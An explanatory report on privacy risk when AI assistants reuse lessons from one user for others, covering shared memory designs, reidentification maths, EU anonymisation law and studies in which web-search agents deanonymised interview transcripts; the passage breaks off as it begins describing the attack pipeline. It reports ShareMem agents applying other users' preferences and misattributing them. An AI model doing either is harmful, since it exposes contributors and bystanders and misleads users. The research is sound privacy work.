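# Reidentification risk when AI assistants reuse lessons from past users

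## How a lesson from one user reaches another

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Many assistants now have some form of memory, in which the software saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones. Usually the notes are used only to help the person who supplied them. Some systems also turn one person's conversations into material for helping other people, because users often bring similar problems and solving each from scratch would repeat work.

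A lesson is a short text that a system distils from past interactions and reuses in later ones. The contributor is the user whose conversation it came from, and a recipient is a different user whose assistant retrieves or repeats it. Lessons for many users are kept in a shared store, a collection that all of their assistants can read. A lesson may still point to its contributor after the software has removed the name. Reidentification is linking such a text back to the person it is about.

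In an invented case, a paediatric dentist in a small town, who took over a parent's practice, asks an assistant how to tell the staff about shorter hours during chemotherapy. The assistant helps with the wording and timing. Months later, a stranger who runs a small business asks nearly the same question. As an example, the assistant says that a children's dentist in a small town, who had taken over a parent's practice, told everyone at a short meeting before the first treatment, and that it went well.

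That illustration consists almost entirely of quasi-identifiers, details that each fit many people but together fit few. It contains no direct identifier, a detail that identifies one person by itself, such as a full name or an email address. Many people are paediatric dentists and many have taken over a family business, but a small town probably doesn't have two people who fit both descriptions. If the stranger lives in that town, the assistant has disclosed that person's cancer diagnosis. This is cross-user leakage, in which information about a contributor reaches a recipient who should not have it.

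A lesson that keeps the story of a particular case, as this one does, is an anecdote. The second user may get an anecdote or a less specific lesson, depending on what the software does between the two conversations.

### From conversation to answer

Chatting with an assistant almost never changes the underlying model. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish three things that people call "memory": what a model learned in training, what it has in front of it during the current exchange, and what the application saves for later. A lesson is normally text that the application saves and the model reads again in a later exchange.

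Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a memory service to developers who build agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools). AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* documents each step of the path from one user to another. When a stretch of conversation looks complete, a model condenses it into an "episode", a record of the situation, the user's intent, how things went and why. An episode always comes from a single session, so it is a shortened account of one case. Another process reads many episodes and writes "reflections", which are closer to lessons. They describe which approaches tend to work for a type of task, which failures recur and what fixed them.

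A private record can become a shared one when it is stored. Each record goes into a namespace, a label that determines which records are grouped together, and the developer chooses how wide it is. Reflections may have a wider namespace than the episodes beneath them, so a developer could store the dentist's episode under the dentist alone and still draw reflections from every user's episodes. AWS warns developers to consider the privacy implications of this, and suggests either adding guardrails or limiting reflections to one user at a time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026) reports that developers can now also group records by organisation, customer or team.

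When a new task arrives, the software searches the store for text with a similar meaning. AWS's service indexes episodes by intent and reflections by use case, so the stranger's question would match the dentist's on "telling staff about reduced hours during treatment" even if the two people shared neither a trade nor a town. The search delivers a case to people whose situation resembles the contributor's, and another dentist in the same county is a good match who may well know the contributor.

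Finally, the software gives the model the retrieved text along with the recipient's question. The model may follow the advice without mentioning its origin, paraphrase it, or retell the case. Only the retelling looks like a leak to the recipient, but the model can repeat the contributor's details once the text is retrieved.

### What each form of reuse keeps

Past experience can travel in four forms, and they differ a good deal in how much of the original they carry.

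| Form | What the system stores | What would remain of the dentist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript as an example | The conversation, or an edited run of its turns | Everything, including phrasing and asides |
| Distilled lesson | A few sentences of advice, with or without the story | Anything from the full anecdote to "tell staff before treatment starts" |
| Skill file | A written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with templates or code | The steps, plus whatever the template copied from the first announcement |
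| Change to the model's weights | Adjusted numbers inside the model | No readable record, though the model may be able to reproduce parts |

AWS advises developers to give an agent transcripts of similar successful episodes so that it can concentrate on the main steps. A lesson can also come with a transcript attached as supporting evidence, in which case careful wording in the lesson does not protect anyone identifiable from the transcript.

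Lessons stored in a model's weights are harder to read than lessons stored as text, which gives past users some protection but does not make them safe. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for agents in separate organisations to learn from each other without pooling raw data. It points out that readable text can disclose a record word for word, whereas an attacker who obtains a change to a model's weights must first reconstruct the data from the numbers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models do not store text like a database. It also says that the company trains its Claude models not to repeat personal data that training may have captured, which would be unnecessary if weights could never hold such data.

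The operator of a shared store can search it for the dentist's case and delete the entry, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

### ShareMem, a worked system

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that tries to separate what other people can reuse from what belongs to one person. Each user has a separate assistant with two kinds of local memory. "Experiences" describe how to do a task, and "preferences" record what that user wants. Only experiences can feed the shared store.

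A lesson reaches other users in two stages, which Hu and colleagues call consolidation. After a session, a language model acting as local manager compares the session with up to five related experiences already stored for that user. It may add an entry, replace one, remove one or do nothing. The accepted edits then go to a second manager, which compares each edit with up to five entries in the shared store and makes its own decision. If a session produces no local edit, the shared store does not change.

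The two-stage process was meant to keep the shared store small and improve results, and it did both. In three runs on a coding benchmark, it left 40, 17 and 1 shared entries. Letting the shared manager read whole sessions directly left 67, 79 and 82, and appending every new experience left more than 460 each time. Scores were highest with the small stores. The process also helps privacy, because the shared manager works from edits instead of whole conversations, and a person could read 40 entries before releasing them.

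Both managers have instructions to replace personal values with slots, placeholders such as {treatment} or {start_date}. In the prompts for one benchmark, Hu and colleagues forbid names, addresses, dates and prices. The prompt that first extracts an experience also rules out cities, health values and concrete examples. For the dentist, a good result might read: "When the owner of a {business} must cut hours because of {treatment}, find out how much the owner wants to disclose, tell {staff} before {start_date}, and name a person to handle questions."

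Nothing in that sentence points to the dentist. But the slots depend entirely on an instruction in a prompt. Hu and colleagues describe no separate program that scans an entry before it enters the shared store, and they report no count of personal values left in entries. It is also unclear how a model should handle a circumstance like the parent's practice, which isn't a name, a date or a health value. This detail bears on the advice because staff who worked for the parent may have known the dentist since childhood, so keeping it could make the lesson more useful.

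In ShareMem, one contributor is enough to create a shared entry, although the local manager has instructions to skip one-off cases. Other designs require repetition. In *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps a common set of rules for managing memory, along with personal rules for unusual users. The system promotes a personal rule to the common set once it recurs across a large enough fraction of the users who have personal rules. They require recurrence because a rule that recurs is more likely to be good, not because it protects privacy.

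ShareMem has a firmer barrier on the recipient's side. A shared experience indicates which preferences to look up, and the recipient's assistant fetches the values from the recipient's own store. The surrounding software restricts queries to that store, so the model cannot retrieve anyone else's preferences even if it follows its prompt badly.

#### What sharing gained

Hu and colleagues tested four models on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on recorded web pages. They divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that each website's training examples belonged to one user and its test tasks to another. They measured step success, the share of steps at which the agent picked both the right page element and the right action. ShareMem raised step success by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a version that drew only on the user's own experiences. Alibaba's Qwen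 3.6-27B gained the most, rising from 43.06 to 47.16 per cent.

The gain from sharing shrank as users had more relevant experience of their own. With Qwen, it fell to 1.30 points when about half of the test tasks had a match from the same website in the user's local memory, and it vanished (−0.13) when nearly all did. So sharing helped most when one user knew a site and the recipient did not, and in that case every lesson about the site traces back to a single contributor. Web navigation is very different from advice about illness, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, the most useful lessons will tend to be those that could have come from the fewest people.

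#### What the audit counted

To see why preferences should stay with their owner, Hu and colleagues also built a permissive variant that retrieved other users' preferences as hints. They reserved seven of the ten retrieval places for the current user when enough entries existed, labelled the rest as coming from other people, and told the model not to apply these in place of the current user's preferences. They audited the failed tasks in which the model had seen another user's preferences. A language model judged each case three times, and they counted the case only when all three judgments agreed.

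On VitaBench 2.0, a benchmark of deliveries, bookings and similar services, the agent had applied another user's preference in 235 of 6,809 such failures. On MemoryCode, a coding benchmark, it had done so in 166 of 4,904. Both rates are about 3.4 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. On MemoryCode, it was 0.33 per cent for DeepSeek's model and 10.69 per cent for Google's Gemma. In one case, the agent ordered a recipient's milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way, and attributed the choice to the recipient's own history. In another, it booked a business-class flight for someone whose task required economy.

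The audit shows that labels and instructions did not reliably stop a model from using text in its context. Its figures are not leak rates, however. The audit examined only failures, so it did not count cases where another user's preference appeared in a successful answer, and the judge's initial screening may have missed cases. It also measured whether the agent followed the wrong person's wishes, not whether the recipient learned anything about a contributor.

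Nobody tested whether a reader could connect a shared ShareMem entry to the user behind it. Hu and colleagues ran every experiment on public benchmarks. In their ethics statement, they call for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing in any real deployment. Their results are evidence that sharing helps agents do tasks, but the slots remain a plausible but unmeasured defence against identification.

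### What current assistants share

OpenAI and Anthropic's published documentation for their consumer assistants does not describe any feature that retrieves one person's case for a stranger. Someone could build the system in the dentist example, and a platform like AWS's gives developers most of the parts, but the example does not describe how ChatGPT or Claude behaves today.

ChatGPT and Claude both keep memory per user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on a user's own past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the owners of a company account cannot view or edit individual memories, but these memories do appear in data exports. Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health by default, so the dentist's chemotherapy should stay out of memory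 unless the dentist opts in. Claude may save details about the practice and the staff as ordinary work context.

Assistants can carry lessons between members of a team. ChatGPT's shared projects have their own memory, which according to OpenAI covers details that members share, and collaborators also work from the same conversation history. In Claude's projects, a member's chats stay private unless that member shares them. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, organises memory by channel, not by person. It can also save notes from any public channel and read them in every channel of the workspace, including private ones. Anthropic describes this memory as "a curated note, not a transcript", although Claude Tag can also read transcripts of earlier sessions in a channel. It keeps separate notes for one-to-one conversations. If the dentist's receptionist mentioned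 the treatment in a public channel and Claude Tag saved it as a workspace note, it could come up again in anyone's channel at the practice.

Programming assistants share lessons within a code repository, the folder where a team keeps a project. According to GitHub, its Copilot assistant stores facts about a repository for everyone who uses its memory feature there, but stores personal preferences only for the user who expressed them. The supporting evidence for a preference may include direct quotes from the user, and administrators of business accounts can view this evidence. The separation only works if people know who will see a note, and GitHub (2026) has changed the permission prompt in Copilot's command-line tool to include this information. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the guide for its code editor, warns that repository facts are "shared, not private notes" and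 should not contain sensitive personal information.

Developer platforms allow wider pooling of lessons. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic offers developers a process called dreaming, which analyses past sessions across several agents and identifies recurring mistakes and preferences common to a team.

Tools for sharing lessons between strangers exist for coding agents. InfoQ (2026) covered Stack Overflow for Agents, a version of the programming question-and-answer site for AI agents, and cq, a similar open-source project from Mozilla. The launch post for cq's hosted service, *cq exchange*, describes private areas and a public commons where agents store and retrieve what they have learned. The project's design document, *Proposal*, rules out personal information, admits "only generalizable learnings", and has humans review what moves from local to global scope. A workaround for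 a software bug usually reveals little about anyone, so these stores are an easier case than advice about staff and illness.

The other way a lesson can pass between strangers is through training, which does use consumer conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' chats unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For personal accounts, it may also train on remembered information. Anthropic uses consumer chats for training when the user allows it, and may also use chats that users submit as feedback or that its systems flag for safety review.

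Both companies try to remove personal details first. OpenAI says it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible", and Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. Cutting the link to an account removes the dentist's email address, but the small town, the parent's practice and the chemotherapy stay in the text unless the filter detects them.

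## Deciding what counts as identification, and by whom

Whether the details left in the dentist's story identify anyone depends on who reads it. A person in another country may not be able to connect it to anyone, while the dentist's receptionist would probably recognise it at once. The answer also depends on what counts as identification, since a lesson can expose someone in at least four ways.

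### Four outcomes

Verbatim disclosure occurs when a recipient sees the contributor's own words or exact details. The assistant in the example paraphrased, so it disclosed nothing verbatim. It would have done so if it had offered the dentist's announcement to staff as a template and left one sentence unchanged, even if that sentence was too bland to identify anyone. A program can detect verbatim disclosure by comparing text, which may partly explain why researchers have concentrated on it. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 per cent dealt with either models repeating their training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8 per cent dealt with leaks through an agent's context, the inference of private attributes or the piecing together of public facts, which are the problems a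 shared store of lessons mostly raises.

A person can be reidentified without being named. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of EU countries, define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently (*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026). On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, perhaps only one person is doing both, and that description is enough to identify them. A patient's mother who thinks "that's our dentist, the one who took over the family practice" has reidentified the dentist even if she can't recall the surname.

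Attribute disclosure is learning something private about a person from a text, whether or not the text names them. For the dentist, the private attribute is cancer. The reader usually has to work out who the person is first, but not always. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that every member of a team answered an anonymous survey and that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5. The manager now knows something about each of them without matching any answer to a name. A lesson could reveal something private in the same way if it included the fact that every practice owner in a small, known group had hidden an illness from staff.

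Some conclusions about a person are not disclosures. From "staff usually prefer to hear before treatment starts", a reader might guess that the dentist's staff preferred it too, but the guess would be just as good if the dentist had never used the assistant. When nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB recommends producing the data again without the person's records and checking whether the inference still works. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the results can differ in a similar comparison.

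Membership means learning that someone used the assistant for this. Suppose the dentist's sister already knows about the cancer and recognises the story. She learns only that the dentist took the question to a chatbot, which might hurt but is hardly a medical secret. But if the store were built from the conversations of an app for cancer patients, membership alone would reveal the diagnosis.

### What each observer already knows

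An observer's auxiliary information is whatever they already know or can look up and combine with the text. A stranger with web search can find professional directories, practice websites and perhaps a local news item about the handover from parent to child. The stranger probably can't find out who is having chemotherapy, so the illness doesn't help them identify the dentist, but they would learn about it if they succeeded. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of gathering scattered public information, which makes "nobody would go to the trouble" a weak defence.

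Colleagues and relatives know things that aren't online, such as who was at the staff meeting. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who may be able to identify someone, and notes that they often have limited access to the data. In one of its worked examples, a research institute sets aside the risk from people who know its patients, because a leaked table would be very unlikely to reach them. The operator of a shared store can't set aside this risk, because the recipients are ordinary users and the search tends to deliver a story to people in similar circumstances, some of whom will know the contributor.

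The assistant may also repeat a story to the user who contributed it, such as a dentist. This reveals no secret, although the dentist may be upset to find the story being reused. Contributors could be useful testers, since a colleague probably wouldn't recognise a lesson that its own contributor can't. But a lesson that the contributor does recognise could still be safe, because the dentist might recognise advice that nobody else ever heard.

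An attacker who sends many queries gets auxiliary information from the store itself. One answer mentions the parent's practice, another the treatment and another an unusual piece of equipment. If the attacker can tell that all of these came from one contributor, the combination fits far fewer people than any single answer. A filter that checks each answer separately will miss this. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) concluded that the two least-protected risks are leakage through combination and leakage through inference across a session. The only mechanism in their survey that covers both is information-flow control, in which the software labels data and keeps the labels when it combines pieces.

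#### People who never used the assistant

The dentist's conversation also describes other people. Say the dentist mentioned a hygienist who took the news badly because her husband had died of the same cancer. If that detail stays in the lesson, anyone who identifies the practice can identify her. She never agreed to anything, and she probably doesn't know the conversation took place. She has no account, so she has no settings to change and no notice to read.

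The parent is in a similar position, because the fact that helps identify the dentist also identifies the parent. Mireshghallah and Li classify bystanders and users as separate groups of victims in privacy incidents. A builder who tests only whether lessons lead back to contributors will miss the hygienist, so the test needs a list of everyone in the conversation.

### Counting the people who match

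A rough calculation shows how much auxiliary information matters. Start with N, the number of people the lesson could be about, and multiply it by the share who fit each detail:

λ = N × p1 × p2 × …

The result, λ (lambda), is the expected number of other people who match. Suppose an observer can list everyone who matches and picks one at random. If there are K other matches, the guess succeeds with probability 1/(K + 1). K will not be exactly λ in every case. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, the success rate averages out to:

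(1 − e^−λ) / λ

Suppose a country has 8,000 paediatric dentists, of whom 400 work in small towns (p1 = 0.05), and 40 of those took over a parent's practice (p2 = 0.1). λ is then 40, and a stranger who finds all 40 and guesses will be right about 2.5 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of dentists are having chemotherapy and the observer can check which ones, perhaps through a job at an insurer, λ drops to 0.4 and the success rate rises to about 82 per cent.

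Most people who might recognise the dentist don't have a list. They know one dentist who fits the description and wonder whether that dentist is the contributor. The chance that they are right is 1/(1 + λ), because the contributor fits the description and, on average, λ other people do too. This chance is a little lower than the success rate with a list, because they haven't ruled anyone else out.

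| What the observer can check | λ | Lists every match and picks one | Knows one person who fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, small town, parent's practice | 40 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Those details, plus shorter hours this year (5% of dentists) | 2 | 43% | 33% |
| Trade, small town, parent's practice, plus chemotherapy (1%) | 0.4 | 82% | 71% |

The observer with the 82 per cent success rate already knows who is having chemotherapy, so learns only that the dentist contributed the story and whatever else is in it. The diagnosis would be news to someone like a patient's father, who has noticed that the practice now closes early but doesn't know why. He has a one in three chance of picking the right dentist. That's enough to start a rumour, and two times in three it would be about the wrong dentist, who is probably well.

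Averages also don't show how sure an observer can be. With λ at 0.4, there is a 67 per cent chance that nobody else matches. In that case, an observer with a complete list of matches would see a single name and know that it was right.

The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change a person's chance of having another. In the example, the step from 400 to 40 is safe because it counts only dentists in small towns. The chemotherapy step is less safe because dentists who inherited a practice may be older than average. If so, more of them will be ill, λ will be higher than 0.4, and the true risk will be lower than 82 per cent.

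Overestimating how many people match a lesson is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the lesson then looks safer than it is. For example, someone might multiply the number of dentists by the share who treat only children and the share who work in small towns. Small towns can rarely support a specialist, so this would predict more matches than exist. It's better to use real counts of the combination where they are available. The starting population, N, can also be smaller than it looks, for instance if the observer knows that the assistant is sold in only one region.

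### How often, and out of what

A contributor learns very little about their own risk from knowing that 1 per cent of lessons are identifiable, because the same rate can expose many contributors or few. Suppose 1,000 people have each contributed 50 lessons, and 500 of the 50,000 lessons identify someone. If each lesson carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance that at least one of a contributor's lessons identifies them is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent, so nearly 400 people are exposed. But if the 500 lessons all came from ten people with very unusual lives, only 1 per cent of contributors are exposed.

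The calculation for independent lessons can also underestimate the risk. A reader who can tell that several lessons came from the same contributor can combine them, and the combination may identify someone even if no single lesson would.

Counting by retrieval gives another answer. A lesson can expose someone only when it is retrieved, and the risk grows with the number of people who retrieve it. If one recipient in 1,000 would recognise the dentist, the chance that at least one person has done so after 200 people retrieve the story is about 18 per cent. An operator who counted leaks per answer would report 0.1 per cent for the same lesson. Operators will probably tend to have this per-answer figure because retrievals are easy to log, but the rate per contributor is closer to what a user deciding whether to take part would want to know.

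### Flows that are wrong without identification

Even if the operator rewrites the dentist's story so that the receptionist couldn't recognise it, the dentist might still object to its reaching a stranger. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this objection makes sense even when the dentist's identity stays secret. As Lahjouji and Colaco summarise it, privacy is a matter of appropriate information flow, and whether a flow is appropriate depends on the context, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms for passing information on.

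Applying the theory means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. The dentist described an illness to an assistant to get help with a staff meeting. Reusing that information for a stranger changes both the recipient and the terms. The hygienist's story has been passed on more times. She told her employer about her husband's death, the employer told the assistant, and the assistant told someone she has never met. She didn't have that in mind when she told her employer, and removing her name doesn't change this.

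Under the theory, sharing information can also be appropriate when everyone knows who is involved. If the dentist and a business partner plan the rota in a shared project, the partner should see the note about shorter hours.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply here because it measures a flow of information against existing norms, and people have barely formed any about assistants that learn from one customer to help another. Doctors have long taught from disguised cases, and many patients would accept that, but it is unclear whether users would accept the same from a software company. The theory also includes no number that a builder could test against. Its main use here is to show that consent remains an issue even after a store of lessons passes every identification test.

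### When European law treats a lesson as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person and does not apply to anonymous information. An operator whose lessons are truly anonymous can therefore share them without any duties under the GDPR, so it matters how the law distinguishes anonymous information from identifiable information.

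In a real case much like the dentist's, the EU's anti-fraud office announced in 2020 that it had uncovered fraud by a Greek scientist, whom it did not name. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), the press release described a promising young woman with a grant of around €1.1 million, whose father worked at the university in question. A German journalist worked out who she was. The European Law Blog (2024) recounts that the EU's General Court at first rejected her claim for damages on the grounds that an investigative journalist with particular knowledge of the matter was not an "average reader". The Court of Justice overturned that decision. Wahl's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* (2025) reports that the General Court then awarded her €50,000 and that Greek courts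 found her innocent of all the charges.

The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* concerns data that the sender can link to people but the receiver perhaps cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* describes how the SRB filtered, categorised and generalised the comments, replaced identities with random codes, and gave Deloitte no means of linking the codes to people. The commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

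The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) found that coded data is not personal data for every holder in all cases, because the coding may actually prevent someone other than the original collector from identifying anyone (press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*). Personal opinions, however, necessarily relate to the people who hold them. The duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on whom the collector could identify at the time of collection, regardless of whom the recipient can identify later.

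The ruling interprets the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR. It suggests that an operator of a shared store who collects the dentist's chat under an account should tell the dentist at that point that other users may receive material drawn from it. The operator can't skip this notice because the recipients won't know who the dentist is.

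The EDPB's draft guidelines build on this ruling. The board adopted them in July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The test is whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable by means someone is reasonably likely to use. The answer can differ between holders of the same information. For information to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be "insignificant", though it need not be zero.

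Several points in the draft make that standard hard for a shared store to meet. The EDPB warns against relying on people having no motive to identify contributors. It does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, so terms of service that forbid recipients from identifying contributors can only supplement technical protection. If an operator is reasonably likely to pass a lesson to someone who may be able to identify the contributor, the lesson is personal data for the operator too. If even one person in a collection is identifiable, the operator must treat the whole collection as containing personal data, unless it handles the parts separately.

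The EDPB proposes three criteria for the technical assessment. The dentist's anecdote would probably fail all of them, while "Tell staff before treatment starts" would pass easily. No Record Isolation requires that no unique combination of details in the data relates to a single individual. According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, No Linkage requires that nobody can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person elsewhere, such as on the practice's website. No Inference requires that nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect them, such as a cancer diagnosis. Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make the data personal, but the operator must then examine whether someone could really be singled out.

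The EDPB gives no probability above which a guess counts as identification. In one of its examples, someone uses a dataset about a big organisation's employees to infer their salaries, but succeeds for only one employee and can't tell which. The board doesn't count that as identification. By that reasoning, the stranger's one chance in forty probably wouldn't count either, but an 82 per cent chance probably would, provided someone with the necessary knowledge is reasonably likely to receive the lesson.

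Turning a conversation into an anonymous lesson is itself processing of personal data, so the operator needs a legal basis for it. Because the dentist's conversation concerns health, the operator must also qualify for one of the GDPR's exemptions for sensitive data.

The definition may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the test would become whether a specific entity can identify the person by the means it is likely to use. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would narrow the concept further than the court had. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, and that the European Parliament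 had yet to settle its position. Under the Commission's version, a company that held lessons without any account data could more easily argue that they were anonymous in its hands, even if a recipient in the dentist's small town could name the dentist.

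## How often anonymised conversations are traced to a person

For 25 years, researchers have measured how easily an outsider can identify people in anonymised data. They started with tables of facts and have only recently begun studying conversations.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 US census that 87 per cent of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, probably had a combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode that nobody else shared. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63 per cent, which is the safer figure to quote. To name these people, an attacker needs a second list that gives names alongside the same details. Such lists can be cheap. Sweeney, for example, bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for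 twenty dollars.

Making one detail vaguer reduced the share of people who were probably unique. The share fell from 87 to 53 per cent when Sweeney replaced the postcode with the town, and to 18 per cent when she used the county instead.

In 2006, Netflix published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, calculated how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings with dates singled out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. For 68 per cent of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days. These were simulations in which the attacker's clues came from the Netflix records. When they compared those records with the public ratings of a few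 dozen users of the film website IMDb, they matched two people but could not confirm either match. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, trace the idea of combining quasi-identifiers in this way back at least 60 years.

Sweeney's later study of hospital records in Washington State is the closest early parallel to tracing an anecdote. The state released a record of each hospital stay with the patient's postcode but no name or address. Local newspapers often name people who go to hospital after a car crash or an assault. Sweeney found 81 such cases from 2011 and matched 35 of them (43 per cent) to exactly one hospital record. A reporter checked the matches by contacting patients. Washington then tightened its rules for releasing the data, according to *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a follow-up study in Maine and Vermont. The 43 per cent applies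 only to people whose hospital stay made the news, a small minority of patients. In the dentist's case, the story would be the anonymous part and a practice website or local newspaper would supply the name, but the matching would work the same way.

### Six of 24, or 43 of 1,250

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Several teams have since tried to identify the interviewees.

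Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the interviews of the 125 scientists. A language model picked out the 24 who mentioned at least one published work, and an agent with web search then looked for publications that fit each description. The agent reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the six were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Others were papers, which narrowed the interviewee's identity to a short list of authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

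The seventh case shows how the risk can grow over time, because a lesson that nobody can trace this year may become traceable when somebody puts a new page online. The agent found earlier papers by a very similar group of authors but none on the project itself, which Li thought was probably still under review and so not yet published.

Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The results therefore apply to lightly redacted transcripts, not to a company's best attempt at anonymisation.

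In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, chosen because they had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of these matches correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. By that count, the agent's precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was 82 per cent. They note that nobody can fully verify these matches or Li's.

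Two later attempts covered all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, who needed identifiable transcripts to test a rewriting tool, kept 53, or 4.2 per cent. (The Li who ran the first attack is an author of both.)

| Attack | Interviews tried | Matches | Share of those tried | Share of the whole group |
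|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned a publication | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | All | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 |
| Li and colleagues | All | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% of 1,250 |

Most of the gap between 25 per cent and 3.4 per cent comes from who was in the sample. When a scientist describes a published project, an attacker can look it up in a public index that lists authors by name. Most office workers haven't published anything that matches their daily work. Wen and Li also found a higher rate among scientists than in the other two groups, and verified only three of the 125 creative workers. The small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With six successes in 24 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 45 per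 cent.

The difference between 43 and 53 probably has more to do with what each team counted. Li and colleagues kept a transcript if the evidence pointed to a specific person or to a small set of people, such as a paper's co-authors. Someone picking one of five co-authors at random would be right only a fifth of the time. Wen and Li required the same named individual to come up in at least three of four separate runs, with high confidence in at least two. They needed a strict rule because a single run was unreliable. Their first pass produced a confident candidate for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the model had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business, leaving 61 named individuals. Repeated runs remove lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake three times, so even the 43 are not certain.

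The 3.4 per cent figure is the most useful of these for someone who runs a shared store, because nobody selected the interviews for being easy to trace. But it comes from professionals talking at length about their work, and it counts only the people one set of tools could find on the public web.

#### Ordinary chats

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also tried to identify people from the scientist interviews and, like Li, identified six. They can't tell whether these are the same six people, because neither team published names.

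Ko and colleagues then tested real ChatGPT conversations, which are closer to what a shared store of lessons would draw on. From 1,916 sessions, a model chose 30 that touched on private matters, leaving out those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. The researchers replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave all 30 to an agent with web search, which identified one person. They could confirm the name was right because the chats came from their own group, with at most 12 possible users. For most of the other conversations, the agent could narrow the search only to a broad group of people.

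This experiment shows that a person can be identified from ordinary chats after masking, but it is far too small to show how often that happens. The result isn't a rate of one in 30, because Ko and colleagues don't know how many people wrote the 30 conversations, and the agent could combine clues from all of them. The identified person's affiliation, research topic, rough location and career dates came up at different points, and none was enough on its own.

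### How an automated attack works

Lermen and colleagues divide their large-scale attack into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. They designed it for an attacker who has two collections of profiles and wants to match the profiles that belong to the same person.

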